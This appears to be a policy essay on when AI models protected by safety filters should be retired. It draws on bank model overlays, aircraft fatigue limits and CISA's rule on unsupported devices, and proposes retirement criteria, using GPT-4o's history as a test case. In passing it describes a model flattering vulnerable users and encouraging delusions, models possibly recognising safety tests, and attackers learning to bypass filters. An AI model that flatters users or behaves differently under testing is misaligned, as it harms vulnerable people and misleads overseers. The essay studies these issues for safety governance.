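For each overlay, a bank should record why it uses the overlay and the criteria for reducing or removing it. It should also set triggers so that prolonged use leads the bank to check and repair the model. Independent reviewers look for the root cause and judge whether the model has a serious deficiency. Decision-makers see the results with and without the overlay. If the same weakness keeps needing an overlay, the bank should consider whether the model's design is wrong and whether to rebuild it.

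The weak point is that each bank writes its own triggers. The principles on overlays set no maximum period, so a bank that wants to avoid rebuilding a model could set a long one. Supervisors can object, but banks don't need their approval for each overlay. After consulting on a draft of the principles, the Prudential Regulation Authority also amended the draft to acknowledge that model adjustments are an important tool for managing risk.

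Progress has been slow. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025) reports that banks were partway through multi-year plans to improve or replace weak models, and that full alignment with SS1/23 would also take several years. Overlays for borrowers struggling with inflation and refinancing had generally shrunk, in some cases because the expected squeeze on incomes had already happened. Many banks had started rebuilding their models before SS1/23 took effect, so SS1/23 explains at most part of the improvement.

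A more recent study by an accounting firm, Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), puts overlays at 9% of loan provisions in 2025, down from 10% in 2024. That share isn't directly comparable with the ECB's figure of a quarter, because the firm counts provisions for all loans, including those already in default, while the ECB counts only provisions for performing loans. If a bank has £100 million of provisions, £40 million of them for performing loans, an overlay of £10 million is 10% by the first measure and 25% by the second. d-fine's *Novel Challenges from Novel Risks* (2026), from a consultancy, reports that top-level adjustments at some European banks were still at 50 to 60% of their pandemic peak.

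US supervisors ask for much less. On April 17, 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. Under the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, a model that no longer performs as expected "may warrant overlays, adjustment, or redevelopment", depending on the bank's own policy. The 2011 version warned that frequent overrides were often a sign that a model needed revising or rebuilding. The regulators left that warning out of the new version, and they do not ask banks for removal criteria or a deadline.

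Regulators will not criticize banks just for ignoring the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the three regulators, says all three plan to ask for information about how banks use these systems. The UK principles, by contrast, cover any model that informs a bank's business decisions, whatever the technology.

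### Aircraft with known weaknesses

Aviation regulators used to accept repeated inspection as a long-term answer to a known structural weakness. If a joint tended to crack, the airline could keep flying the aircraft without strengthening the joint, as long as mechanics inspected it after a set number of flights.

In April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost the upper part of its forward fuselage in flight, killing a flight attendant. The airline had relied on people noticing structural damage in time. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, US accident investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the "significant disbonding and fatigue damage" that led a joint to fail.

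After the accident, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, moved towards terminating modifications, which replace or strengthen the weak part so that the airline can stop the special inspections. The FAA could order inspections in the meantime and also set a number of flights by which the airline had to make the modification. It reasoned that removing the source of a crack is safer in the long run than looking for the crack indefinitely.

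This works only for weaknesses that somebody has already found. The FAA's *Aging Airplane Program* (2010) addresses a harder problem, widespread fatigue damage. Pressurising and depressurising the cabin on each flight strains the metal slightly. Over time, small cracks can form in many places at once and may join up so quickly that the structure fails before the next inspection.

An invented example shows why more careful inspection might not help. Mechanics inspect a joint every 1,000 flights, and each inspection has a 10% chance of missing a visible crack. If a single crack takes 4,000 flights to grow from visible to dangerous, they inspect it four times in that period, and the chance of missing it every time is one in 10,000. If several cracks join up and become dangerous within 500 flights of becoming visible, half of the time no inspection takes place in that period. The chance of missing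 the damage is 55%, and even perfect inspections would reduce it only to 50%.

The FAA's answer was a limit of validity, the number of flights or flying hours up to which the manufacturer has shown that widespread fatigue damage will not occur. The manufacturer has to support this limit with tests, analysis and, if available, experience from the most heavily used aircraft. Airlines may not fly an aircraft past the limit unless the FAA approves an extension. Anyone can apply for one, but the application needs the same kind of evidence as the original limit.

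The FAA had first proposed to call this an "initial operational limit". The new name is more accurate because the limit marks where the evidence for an aircraft's safety ends, and the aircraft doesn't suddenly become dangerous on the next flight.

Inspections continue under this rule. The FAA expected most manufacturers to set limits that depended on inspections or modifications during the aircraft's service, and it would make those compulsory. A temporary safeguard can therefore still extend an aircraft's service, but only for as long as the evidence supports the aircraft and its safeguards together.

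The rule was slow to arrive, and its expected effect was modest. Some commenters on the FAA's 2006 proposal wanted it withdrawn, or wanted maintenance programmes instead of a limit. The FAA kept the limit but dropped a requirement to evaluate most repairs and alterations, which made the rule much cheaper. AviationPros' *FAA Adopts “Comprehensive Solution” to Widespread Fatigue on Aging Aircraft* (2010) reports that manufacturers had 18 to 60 months to comply and airlines had 30 to 72 months, so the last deadlines fell almost three decades after the Aloha accident.

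The FAA predicted that the limit would force just one aircraft into retirement in 20 years. It put the cost at $3.6 million and the benefit at $4.8 million, both in present value. The benefit came from replacing emergency repairs with planned maintenance, and the FAA did not include the value of any accidents prevented. Although the limit retires almost no aircraft, it requires manufacturers to produce evidence they might not otherwise have gathered.

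It is hard to tell whether the rule has prevented accidents, because there were few cases to begin with. The FAA discussed about a dozen incidents and accidents involving this damage between 1988 and 2010. At that rate, there would be about eight in the next 15 years. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a one-in-ten chance of seeing half that many or fewer.

### Network equipment past its support date

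When a computer system has a security flaw, its owner can sometimes block attacks without fixing the flaw. A filter in front of the system inspects incoming traffic and discards anything that looks like an attempt to exploit the flaw. Security engineers call this a virtual patch. It gives the owner time to install a real patch, but the manufacturer may never release one for equipment it no longer supports.

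Filters get old too. A firewall filters traffic between an organisation's network and the internet, and attackers can use flaws in the firewall's own software to get in. In 2025, during a campaign of such attacks, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued an emergency order to federal agencies. The order, *Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices*, required them to find all their firewalls of certain Cisco models, check them for intrusions and disconnect any that were past the end of support.

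In February 2026, CISA issued a broader directive instead of waiting for the next emergency. It covers edge devices, such as firewalls and remote-work gateways, which connect an organisation's network to the outside world. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines a device as unsupported when its manufacturer no longer looks for software defects or issues security updates.

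Particle.news' *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Replace Unsupported Edge Devices* lists the deadlines, which give these approximate dates:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Update supported devices that are running unsupported software |
| May 2026 | List their unsupported edge devices |
| February 2027 | Remove devices that were already past support |
| August 2027 | Replace all the unsupported devices they have identified |
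| February 2028 | Have a system for continually finding such devices |

Agencies can delay the immediate updates if installing them would break a critical function, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. CISA's directive binds only federal civilian agencies, but it also reaches companies that run network equipment or host services for them, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate*. CISA urges everyone else to follow the same steps. An organisation that can't replace a device at once should at least install the last supported version of its software.

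It is too early to judge the results. By early December 2026, only the deadline for listing devices had passed, and the first compulsory removals were two months away.

The directive relies on manufacturers to decide when support ends, even though they profit when customers have to buy new equipment. A company could end support early for a device that is still sound, and agencies would have to replace it. The advantage is that nobody has to argue about how dangerous a particular firewall is, because the manufacturer either supports it or does not.

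### What the rules share

A good rule for temporary safeguards sets an expiry date, specifies the permanent fix and lets an outside party refuse an extension. The industries have adopted these features to different degrees.

| Rule | When the safeguard expires | Permanent fix | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank principles | When the bank's own criteria or triggers say so | A recalibrated or rebuilt model | Supervisors review the bank's practices |
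| US bank guidance | No expiry | The bank's choice | Only for unsafe practices or breaches of law |
| Aircraft modification orders | After a set number of flights | A specified modification | The FAA |
| Limit of validity | After a set number of flights or hours | None; the aircraft stops flying unless new evidence supports an extension | The FAA must approve any extension |
| CISA directive | On a calendar date | A supported device | CISA sets the dates |

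With an expiry date, managers have to explain why a weak model should stay in service. Otherwise, an engineer who wants to replace it has to persuade them to spend money on a problem that seems to be under control. Because the date can be wrong, the FAA allows extensions when there is new evidence.

An order that names the permanent fix makes it harder to replace one temporary measure with another. An airline can't satisfy an order to strengthen a joint by promising to inspect it more often, but a US bank can respond to a failing model by adding an overlay and then enlarging it when it stops working.

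Outside control matters because the organisation often saves money by waiting. The ECB observed that banks have "natural incentives" not to improve their accounting for expected losses, because better information usually means larger provisions. After the ECB made recommendations to individual banks, the share that provided for climate and environmental risks rose from 16% to 55% in a year. This shows that supervisors can get banks to cover a neglected risk, but banks often do so with another overlay. Getting them to rebuild their models has taken much longer.

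Overlays have persisted in banking, where the deadlines are weakest, which fits the idea that firm deadlines help. But banks also face new risks every year, whereas a weak joint on an aircraft remains the same problem, so the comparison doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from the rules.

### Where AI models differ

The biggest difference is that nobody has agreed how often an AI model may fail. The FAA's rule rests on a requirement that a damaged structure still withstand certain loads. Engineers can dispute a calculation, but they know what the aircraft has to do. No comparable standard sets a limit on flattering answers or bad drug doses per million answers from a language model.

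Reviewers don't even agree on which answers to count, as OpenAI found when clinicians rated ChatGPT's answers. Suppose a rule required developers to withdraw any model that gave more than one harmful answer in 10,000. In the same 100,000 answers, one honest reviewer might count six harmful ones and another might count 14. The limit would be 10, so the model would pass with the first reviewer and fail with the second. A developer allowed to choose the reviewer could keep the model in service by choosing the first.

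Once borrowers repay or default, a bank can compare its losses with the model's forecast and with the overlay. An AI developer has no such record of hidden harm, so a drop in its count of failures could mean that the model improved or that people stopped reporting them.

Aircraft and AI models also fail for different reasons. Every flight strains an aircraft's metal, so it makes sense to limit the number of flights, but counting a model's answers would not work because its weights don't wear out. People take a model beyond the evidence when they change how they use it, for example when a hospital adopts it for a task nobody tested.

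Banking has a closer equivalent to that problem. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to work out a model's operating boundaries, the range of conditions in which it should perform acceptably. A model built when inflation was low might be unreliable once inflation rises above anything in its data, even if it is only a year old. Yet in 2025 the regulator found that some banks had no process for monitoring these boundaries and no plan to introduce one. The range of things people ask a chatbot is also much harder to describe than inflation, which is a single published number.

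A permanent fix is also harder to specify for an AI model. A mechanic who fits a stronger joint and an agency that buys a supported firewall both have a fairly good idea of what they will get. An order to "retrain the model" doesn't guarantee a fix, because the new model may have the same fault.

CISA's directive sets a deadline based only on whether a manufacturer still maintains a device, which shows that regulators can set deadlines without agreeing on a failure rate. But an AI developer can keep updating the filters around a model long after it stops trying to repair the model itself. A rule based only on whether the product still receives updates would treat that model as fully supported.

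## What should trigger the retirement of a model?

The best trigger for retiring a model is a successor that does less harm when both have their safeguards on. Developers can easily put off that comparison, so it needs a deadline, and someone outside the product team should judge the result. Governments can already force a model out of service, but the rules for doing so are vague about when a safety wrapper stops being enough.

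### Steps short of a shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists five kinds of action a developer can take after finding a danger in a model already in use: blocking particular users, capping how much people use the model, restricting its features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. A shutdown can include a ban on bringing the model back until independent reviewers approve.

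The restrictions on features include output filters and further training to remove a dangerous skill, so the scheme doesn't favour repairing a model over wrapping it. Under the scheme, developers should decide in advance what will trigger each step. In one example, the developer finds evidence that somebody has used its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It calls an emergency meeting and keeps the model running only for customers whose safety depends on it. Everyone else goes back to the previous generation until the developer blocks the method or removes the skill. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends the same approach.

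Retirement triggers work best for sudden incidents. Emotional dependence on a chatbot builds up over months, so no single event would trigger retirement. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to assess models in service for such gradual risks. They also worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as more products come to depend on them.

Developers' own safety policies have a similar gap. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company has since revised, covered models that turned out to be too dangerous for their existing safeguards. Anthropic would first wrap the model in interim measures, such as blocking some answers or sending some requests to a weaker model. If those didn't reduce the risk enough, it would withdraw the model until stronger safeguards were ready. But the policy's thresholds concerned catastrophic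 dangers such as help with weapons, so a model that merely flattered vulnerable people would not have reached them.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Fable and Mythos models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, probably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department later allowed access for certain trusted partners and lifted the remaining controls on June 30. General access returned the next day, 19 days after the letter.

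Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order at the time. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

It is also unclear why the withdrawal ended. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* says it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

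The order shows that a government can get a hosted model out of service almost at once. But it's a poor guide to when to retire models, because developers can't plan for an unpublished test. The company also responded by adding a new classifier, which put a stronger wrapper around the same model. That may well have been the right remedy for a jailbreak. But export controls restrict who can use a model, so they would be little help against one that gave American patients the wrong drug doses.

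### What European regulators can do

The EU's AI Act is broader. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules will have to immediately correct it, withdraw it from sale, disable it, or recall it from the people who already have it. "High-risk" is a legal category that includes AI used in hiring, education and access to essential services. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2, 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

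Most general chatbots fall outside that category. For these, Article 93 lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the underlying model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and gave the AI Office, the Commission's specialist regulator, more enforcement work. The Office now supervises most products whose maker also developed the model inside them, such as ChatGPT, as well as AI built into very large platforms such as X. It can order a company to comply by a deadline and charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €1.4 million a day.

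A wrapper can be enough to satisfy the Office. A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding and close the case. A promise to install a better filter could presumably qualify. The Office can reopen the case if the facts change or the company breaks its commitments.

The new EU ban on AI that makes fake nude images of real people explicitly accepts wrappers as a defence. A general image model that could easily make such pictures is lawful if it has adequate safeguards, such as cleaner training data, training the model to refuse, or filters. The provider can choose among them, but the safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably work, and the provider must respond when people get round them. A filter that was adequate in 2026 might therefore not be adequate in 2028. This is a sensible way to regulate wrappers because it allows a model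 to stay in service only while its safeguards meet the current standard.

### When the law makes retraining dearer than a filter

High-risk systems already on the market when the new duties begin can stay on sale without meeting them as long as their design doesn't change significantly. Further units of the same type and model can go on sale too. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that after a significant change, the provider has to comply in full, including a formal assessment of the system. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

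Suppose a company has a hiring tool that unfairly marks down some applicants. A filter would cost 10 units and prevent 50 units of harm over the tool's remaining life. Retraining would cost 30 and prevent 90, so its net benefit would be 60, compared with 40 for the filter. But if retraining ended the grace period and full compliance cost another 40 units, its net benefit would fall to 20. Even a company that cared about all the harm might then choose the filter. The calculation leaves out any benefits of compliance itself, such as uncovering other faults.

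The law doesn't distinguish between weights and wrappers. A recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, equates a "significant change" with what the Act elsewhere calls a "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. A drastic new filter could meet that definition, and a light round of retraining might not. But a cautious lawyer would probably worry more about retraining, because it can change the model's behaviour almost anywhere.

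Providers of newer systems can reduce this problem by describing future retraining in their first assessment, but a system that went on sale before the deadline may never have had one. The safest way to keep the grace period is to change nothing, which is worse than adding a filter.

The rule could also give customers a new reason to ask developers to keep old models running. If OpenAI withdraws the snapshot inside a hiring tool, the tool's maker has to switch to another model and might lose its grace period. Lawmakers could avoid this by ending the grace period on a fixed date, or by giving companies extra time to complete the assessment when they change a model to repair a documented fault.

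### Should models in service have to meet the release standard?

In November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Amodei also wants legislation that could block the deployment of models whose safety hasn't kept up with their capability (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

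A wrapper can become inadequate after release too, because attackers learn and the model's users change. Developers should therefore test the wrappers on models in service as seriously as the wrappers on new models. But a failed test shouldn't always have the same result, because withdrawing a model in service disrupts people who depend on it, while nobody has built anything on an unreleased model.

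Let $b$ be a model's monthly benefit and $h$ its monthly harm with the wrapper on, both compared with what people would use instead. A developer should release the model only if $b > h$. If the model is already in service, with $n$ months left and a one-off withdrawal cost of $C$, withdrawing it is right when

$$(h - b) \times n > C.$$

Suppose a model provides 20 units of benefit a month, has a year of service left, and withdrawing it would cause a loss of 60 units. If it does 23 units of harm a month, it shouldn't be released. But if it is already in service, keeping it is better, because withdrawal would prevent only 36 units of net harm over the year. At 30 units of harm a month, withdrawal would prevent 120 units of net harm and is clearly right.

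Developers could abuse this difference. A company that quickly gets millions of people attached to a model will find it easier to argue that withdrawing it would be too disruptive. One remedy is for the developer to stop accepting new users as soon as a model falls below the release standard, so that $C$ stops growing while the developer works on a repair.

Anthropic's pause on releasing a new model also keeps older ones in use for longer. If the new model were better behaved but too useful to criminals, a weak classifier would delay the retirement of its less well-behaved predecessor. Anthropic could reduce this problem by releasing the new model to vetted customers first, as it did with Mythos 5.

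### An expiry date for the safety evidence

Under this criterion, a developer's test results would justify keeping a model in service only until a set date and for the kinds of use the tests covered. To keep it longer, the developer would have to repeat the tests with current attacks and a new sample of user requests. This adapts the aviation rule that grounds an aircraft once it has flown more than its safety evidence covers.

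As in aviation, someone would have to make a case for keeping a model in service past a set time limit. Snapshots have a median service life of 16 months, so a one-year limit would affect more than half of them. A three-year limit would affect hardly any.

A model's weights don't wear out, so any expiry date is somewhat arbitrary, and renewal could turn into paperwork. Changes in use are a better guide. Suppose a developer tested its model on homework and programming, and a year later 8% of conversations are from people seeking emotional support. The test results don't cover those conversations, even if they are recent. A developer can estimate that share from a sample of its logs, so a rule could require new tests once an untested use passes, say, 2% of conversations.

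### A limit on harm when the wrapper fails

A developer could also set a limit on how much damage the model would do if its wrapper stopped working. Let $r$ be the rate of seriously harmful answers without the wrapper, $v$ the number of requests a day, and $d$ the days it would take to notice the failure and restore protection. The criterion is

$$r \times v \times d \le L,$$

where $L$ is the largest number of harmful answers the developer will accept from one failure. If a model handles ten million requests a day and one bare answer in 100,000 is seriously harmful, a two-day failure produces 200 harmful answers. With a limit of 50, the developer would have to make the model four times safer, or detect and fix the failure within half a day.

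Wrappers can fail for many users at once, because one good jailbreak spreads quickly. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose filters work well until attackers practise on a leaked rival model and learn to bypass the filters. The company can't fix the weaknesses fast enough, so it removes its model from the market.

However, this limit could rule out almost every advanced model if it applied to dangerous skills. Anthropic, for example, wouldn't want to train away the hacking skills it sells to Mythos customers. The limit makes more sense for faults that nobody wants, such as encouraging delusions. For dangerous skills, developers have to rely on several independent safeguards and limit who has access.

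### A count of failed patches

If a developer keeps patching the same fault, wrappers may not be able to contain it. UK bank supervisors already ask banks to consider rebuilding a model that repeatedly needs manual correction for the same weakness.

Two failed patches can be strong evidence that a fault is hard to contain. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of faults are easy to contain, and each patch for them has an 80% chance of working. The other 30% are hard to contain, and each patch has only a 10% chance. After one failed patch, the probability that the fault is hard to contain rises from 30% to 66%. After two, it is 90%, provided that the second patch was based on a different idea from the first.

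Developers could easily game a limit on the number of patches for the same fault. They could combine several patches into one, describe the fault in two ways, or stop patching to stay under the limit, which would leave users worse off. Counting patches would also penalise the routine updates that any filter against hackers needs. It's better to count how often the fault comes back after the developer has declared it fixed, using reports from outside testers as well as the developer's own. Reaching the limit should trigger an attempt at retraining, since retiring the model makes little sense if the only available successor has the same fault.

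### A successor that does better on the same tests

This criterion is the closest to what makes a model overdue for replacement. The developer runs both models on the same prompts, each with its own wrapper, and compares their failures.

Suppose it uses 10,000 prompts. On 60 of them only the old model fails, and on 30 only the new one does. Prompts on which both fail or both succeed don't affect the difference. The new model has 30 fewer failures, and a standard calculation for paired results gives a 95% range of about 11 to 49:

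$$(60-30) \pm 1.96\sqrt{60+30-\tfrac{(60-30)^2}{10{,}000}} \approx 30 \pm 19.$$

If the developer had promised to begin retiring the model once a successor failed at least 10 fewer times in 10,000, it should begin now. The developer needs a margin like this because the largest companies release models every few months, and making customers switch for each tiny improvement would cost more than it saved.

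The prompts might miss the harm that matters, and the models might recognise them as a test, so the developer should include a sample of real conversations. The old model's users also need the successor to be a real substitute, and safety tests can't establish that. A developer could avoid comparing the models, so this criterion works best with an expiry date that forces the comparison.

### Choosing the smallest adequate repair

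Medical statisticians have a formal way of deciding how much of a model to change. Hospitals use prediction models to estimate, for example, a patient's risk of dying after heart surgery, and these estimates often become less accurate as patients and treatments change. In 2017, Vergouwe and colleagues proposed a procedure for choosing the smallest update that the data support.

A typical model turns $q$ facts about the patient, such as age and kidney function, into a probability of death $p$:

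$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_qx_q.$$

*Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction*, which applied the procedure to Dutch heart-valve patients, lists four options for the hospital. It can leave the model alone. It can change only $a$, which raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk. It can change $a$ and also multiply all the $b$ values by the same factor. Or it can refit the model by estimating every number again from recent patients.

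Refitting always matches the recent data at least as well as the other options, because it has more numbers to adjust. The procedure asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would explain. It measures fit by the log-likelihood $\ell$, which is higher when the model gave higher probabilities to what actually happened, and calculates

$$2(\ell_{refitted} - \ell_{simpler}).$$

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* describes the order of the tests and extends them to more than two outcomes. The hospital first compares the original model with a refitted one and keeps the original if refitting is not significantly better. Otherwise it tests the model with a new $a$ against the refitted one, then the model with a new $a$ and a common factor, and adopts the first that refitting doesn't significantly improve on. If refitting significantly improves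 on all three, the hospital uses the refitted model.

Here is an invented example with five facts about each patient:

| Version | Log-likelihood | Gain from refitting | Gain needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −520 | 32 | 12.6 |
| New $a$ only | −508 | 8 | 11.1 |
| Refitted model | −504 | – | – |

The original model fails the test, but changing $a$ is enough, so the hospital changes only $a$. Starting with the largest comparison keeps the overall chance of an unnecessary update close to the chosen level, usually 5%. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that this method led to fewer updates than any of the other strategies it compared.

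The procedure would suit small AI models that predict something measurable, such as whether a borrower will default, but it doesn't transfer directly to language models. A hospital eventually learns which patients died, but a chatbot's developer rarely learns which answers did harm. The procedure also requires refitting the model before the first test, which takes seconds for a small formula but would mean retraining a language model. Finally, the statistical cutoffs assume that the four options are nested, meaning that each smaller change is a special case of refitting. They don't apply to a filter, because adding one is not a special case of retraining.

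Another problem is that the procedure keeps the original model unless there is strong evidence for changing it. This is reasonable when an unnecessary update might make predictions worse, but when a fault could kill people, a developer might sensibly require strong evidence for keeping the model instead.

The medical procedure is still useful for its order of comparison. It starts with how much better the most thorough repair would be, and allows a smaller repair only if its benefit comes close. Developers tend to ask whether a new wrapper improves on the bare model, and it nearly always does. Following the medical procedure, they would instead compare the wrapped old model with the best available successor.

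Simple patches fix some faults better than others. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* warns that simple adjustments work poorly when the effects of individual factors have changed. Similarly, a system prompt that makes a model more cautious about everything won't help much if the model is overconfident about drug doses and already too cautious about diet.

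### A decision-maker outside the product team

A product team sees the complaints and lost revenue that follow a model's withdrawal, but it may never see the harm that the withdrawal prevents. That is a good reason to give someone else the power to withdraw a model. To check whether a company has really done so, an outsider could ask who has that power, whether the product team can overrule them, and how quickly they must respond to a warning.

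O'Brien and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance who can withdraw a model, though they leave open who that should be. Their examples include Toyota, where any worker on the production line can stop it, and Amazon, where customer service staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects. In vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board can order a pause after a participant falls ill. The board investigates before recommending a restart, and regulators then review the recommendation. This arrangement suits a model whose fault nobody understands yet, because it makes stopping easier than restarting.

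But outsiders have biases too. They take the blame for harm they fail to prevent but rarely for benefits that people lose, so they may withdraw too many models. They also know less about how customers use the model. The June order shows another risk. An outside authority that gives no public reasons is hard to correct when it makes a mistake.

According to Johnson, Anthropic has given outside evaluators, including METR and SecureBio, "employee-like access" to its models. As a starting point, these evaluators could judge whether the evidence for keeping a model was still good enough and publish their view. They couldn't withdraw a model through access alone, but a company that overruled them would have to explain why.

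### When GPT-4o would have met the criteria

GPT-4o's history provides real dates for testing these rules. The thresholds below are illustrative, and choosing them after the event makes any rule look better than it would have at the time.

| Criterion | Threshold | When GPT-4o met it |
|---|---|---|
| Expired evidence | One year after first release | May 13, 2025 |
| Expired evidence | One year after the last change of weights | About March 2026, after it had left ChatGPT |
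| Harm without the wrapper | A limit on harmful answers with the router off | Unknown; OpenAI could have tested this by September 27, 2025 |
| Repeated patches | A second wrapper for flattery and its effects | September 27, 2025 |
| Better successor | Fewer bad answers in expert ratings | October 27, 2025, at the latest |
| Outside decision-maker | None, since this settles who decides | First real occasion in March 2025 |

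The two expiry dates are ten months apart because OpenAI kept changing the weights. Setting a new expiry date for each version is reasonable only if the developer repeats all the relevant tests, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. When the model expired, OpenAI would have repeated the same inadequate tests. A rule based on changes in use might have worked sooner, since OpenAI's leaders were receiving worrying emails from users in March 2025.

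The patch count depends on treating the April system prompt and the September router as fixes for the same fault. Someone who considers flattery and acute distress separate problems would count one patch for each. Counting only failures would give no retirement date, because OpenAI hasn't published how often the router missed a message.

The successor criterion gives the most convincing retirement date, October 27, when OpenAI published the expert ratings that favoured the latest GPT-5. Even a perfect router could only have matched that model on sensitive messages. GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another 109 days. Many subscribers would have said that GPT-5 wasn't a real substitute, so the criterion is better for judging safety than benefit.

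Proper notice would have used up most of those 109 days. With three months' notice from October 27, GPT-4o would have left ChatGPT on January 27, 2026, 17 days earlier than it did. With 30 days' notice, it would have left 79 days earlier. Closing the model to new users in October would have helped more, and people who already relied on it would still have had time to adjust.

For the snapshots that OpenAI sells to software developers, the right answer depends on how a company uses them. A one-year limit on the November 2024 snapshot would have expired 14 months before the snapshot's planned shutdown in January 2027. A company that uses it to summarise invoices could easily renew the evidence by checking a few hundred summaries. A company that runs a companion app would need much better evidence, which it might not be able to get.

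### Making retirement less costly

A developer that lowers $C$ can more easily withdraw a bad model on time, but much of this work has to happen before anything goes wrong. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and customers agree in advance on a fallback, such as an earlier model, ordinary software or a human operator, and write it into their contracts. A hospital with a working fallback could accept a week's notice instead of the six months it might otherwise need.

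Advance notice is less useful if customers can't rebuild what they lose. Some of OpenAI's customers have trained their own versions of GPT-4o, which will shut down with the original on January 14, 2027. On January 6, OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start new training jobs on its self-service platform. A customer that waits until the last week to switch models will have to rely on prompts or find another supplier. A developer that retires a model for safety reasons should keep its training tools available until customers have switched.

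For people attached to a model, a gradual withdrawal is probably kinder than a sudden one, and it avoids protests like the one that made OpenAI reverse itself in August 2025. The developer could close the model to new users, announce a final date and help people export their conversations. It should be more cautious about granting exceptions to the people most affected by the model's fault. The most attached users of a sycophantic model may include those it is harming, and giving them an unlimited extension would defeat the purpose of retiring it.

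Researchers need access to a model for longer than the public does. Anthropic lists restrictions on research among the downsides of retirement, because researchers can still learn a lot by comparing old models with new ones. If a company withdraws a model before anyone understands its fault, comparing it with its successor might be the only way to find out whether the successor has the same fault. A few approved researchers could study the model on the developer's own computers with little risk to anyone else.

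All this depends on keeping the weights, which Anthropic calls a small, low-cost step. A developer that can bring a model back can retire it on weaker evidence. The exception to keeping the weights is a model with skills that could cause a catastrophe, because someone could steal the stored weights. O'Brien and colleagues list destroying a model as a possible response, but destroying one over an ordinary fault would remove the evidence researchers need to understand the fault.
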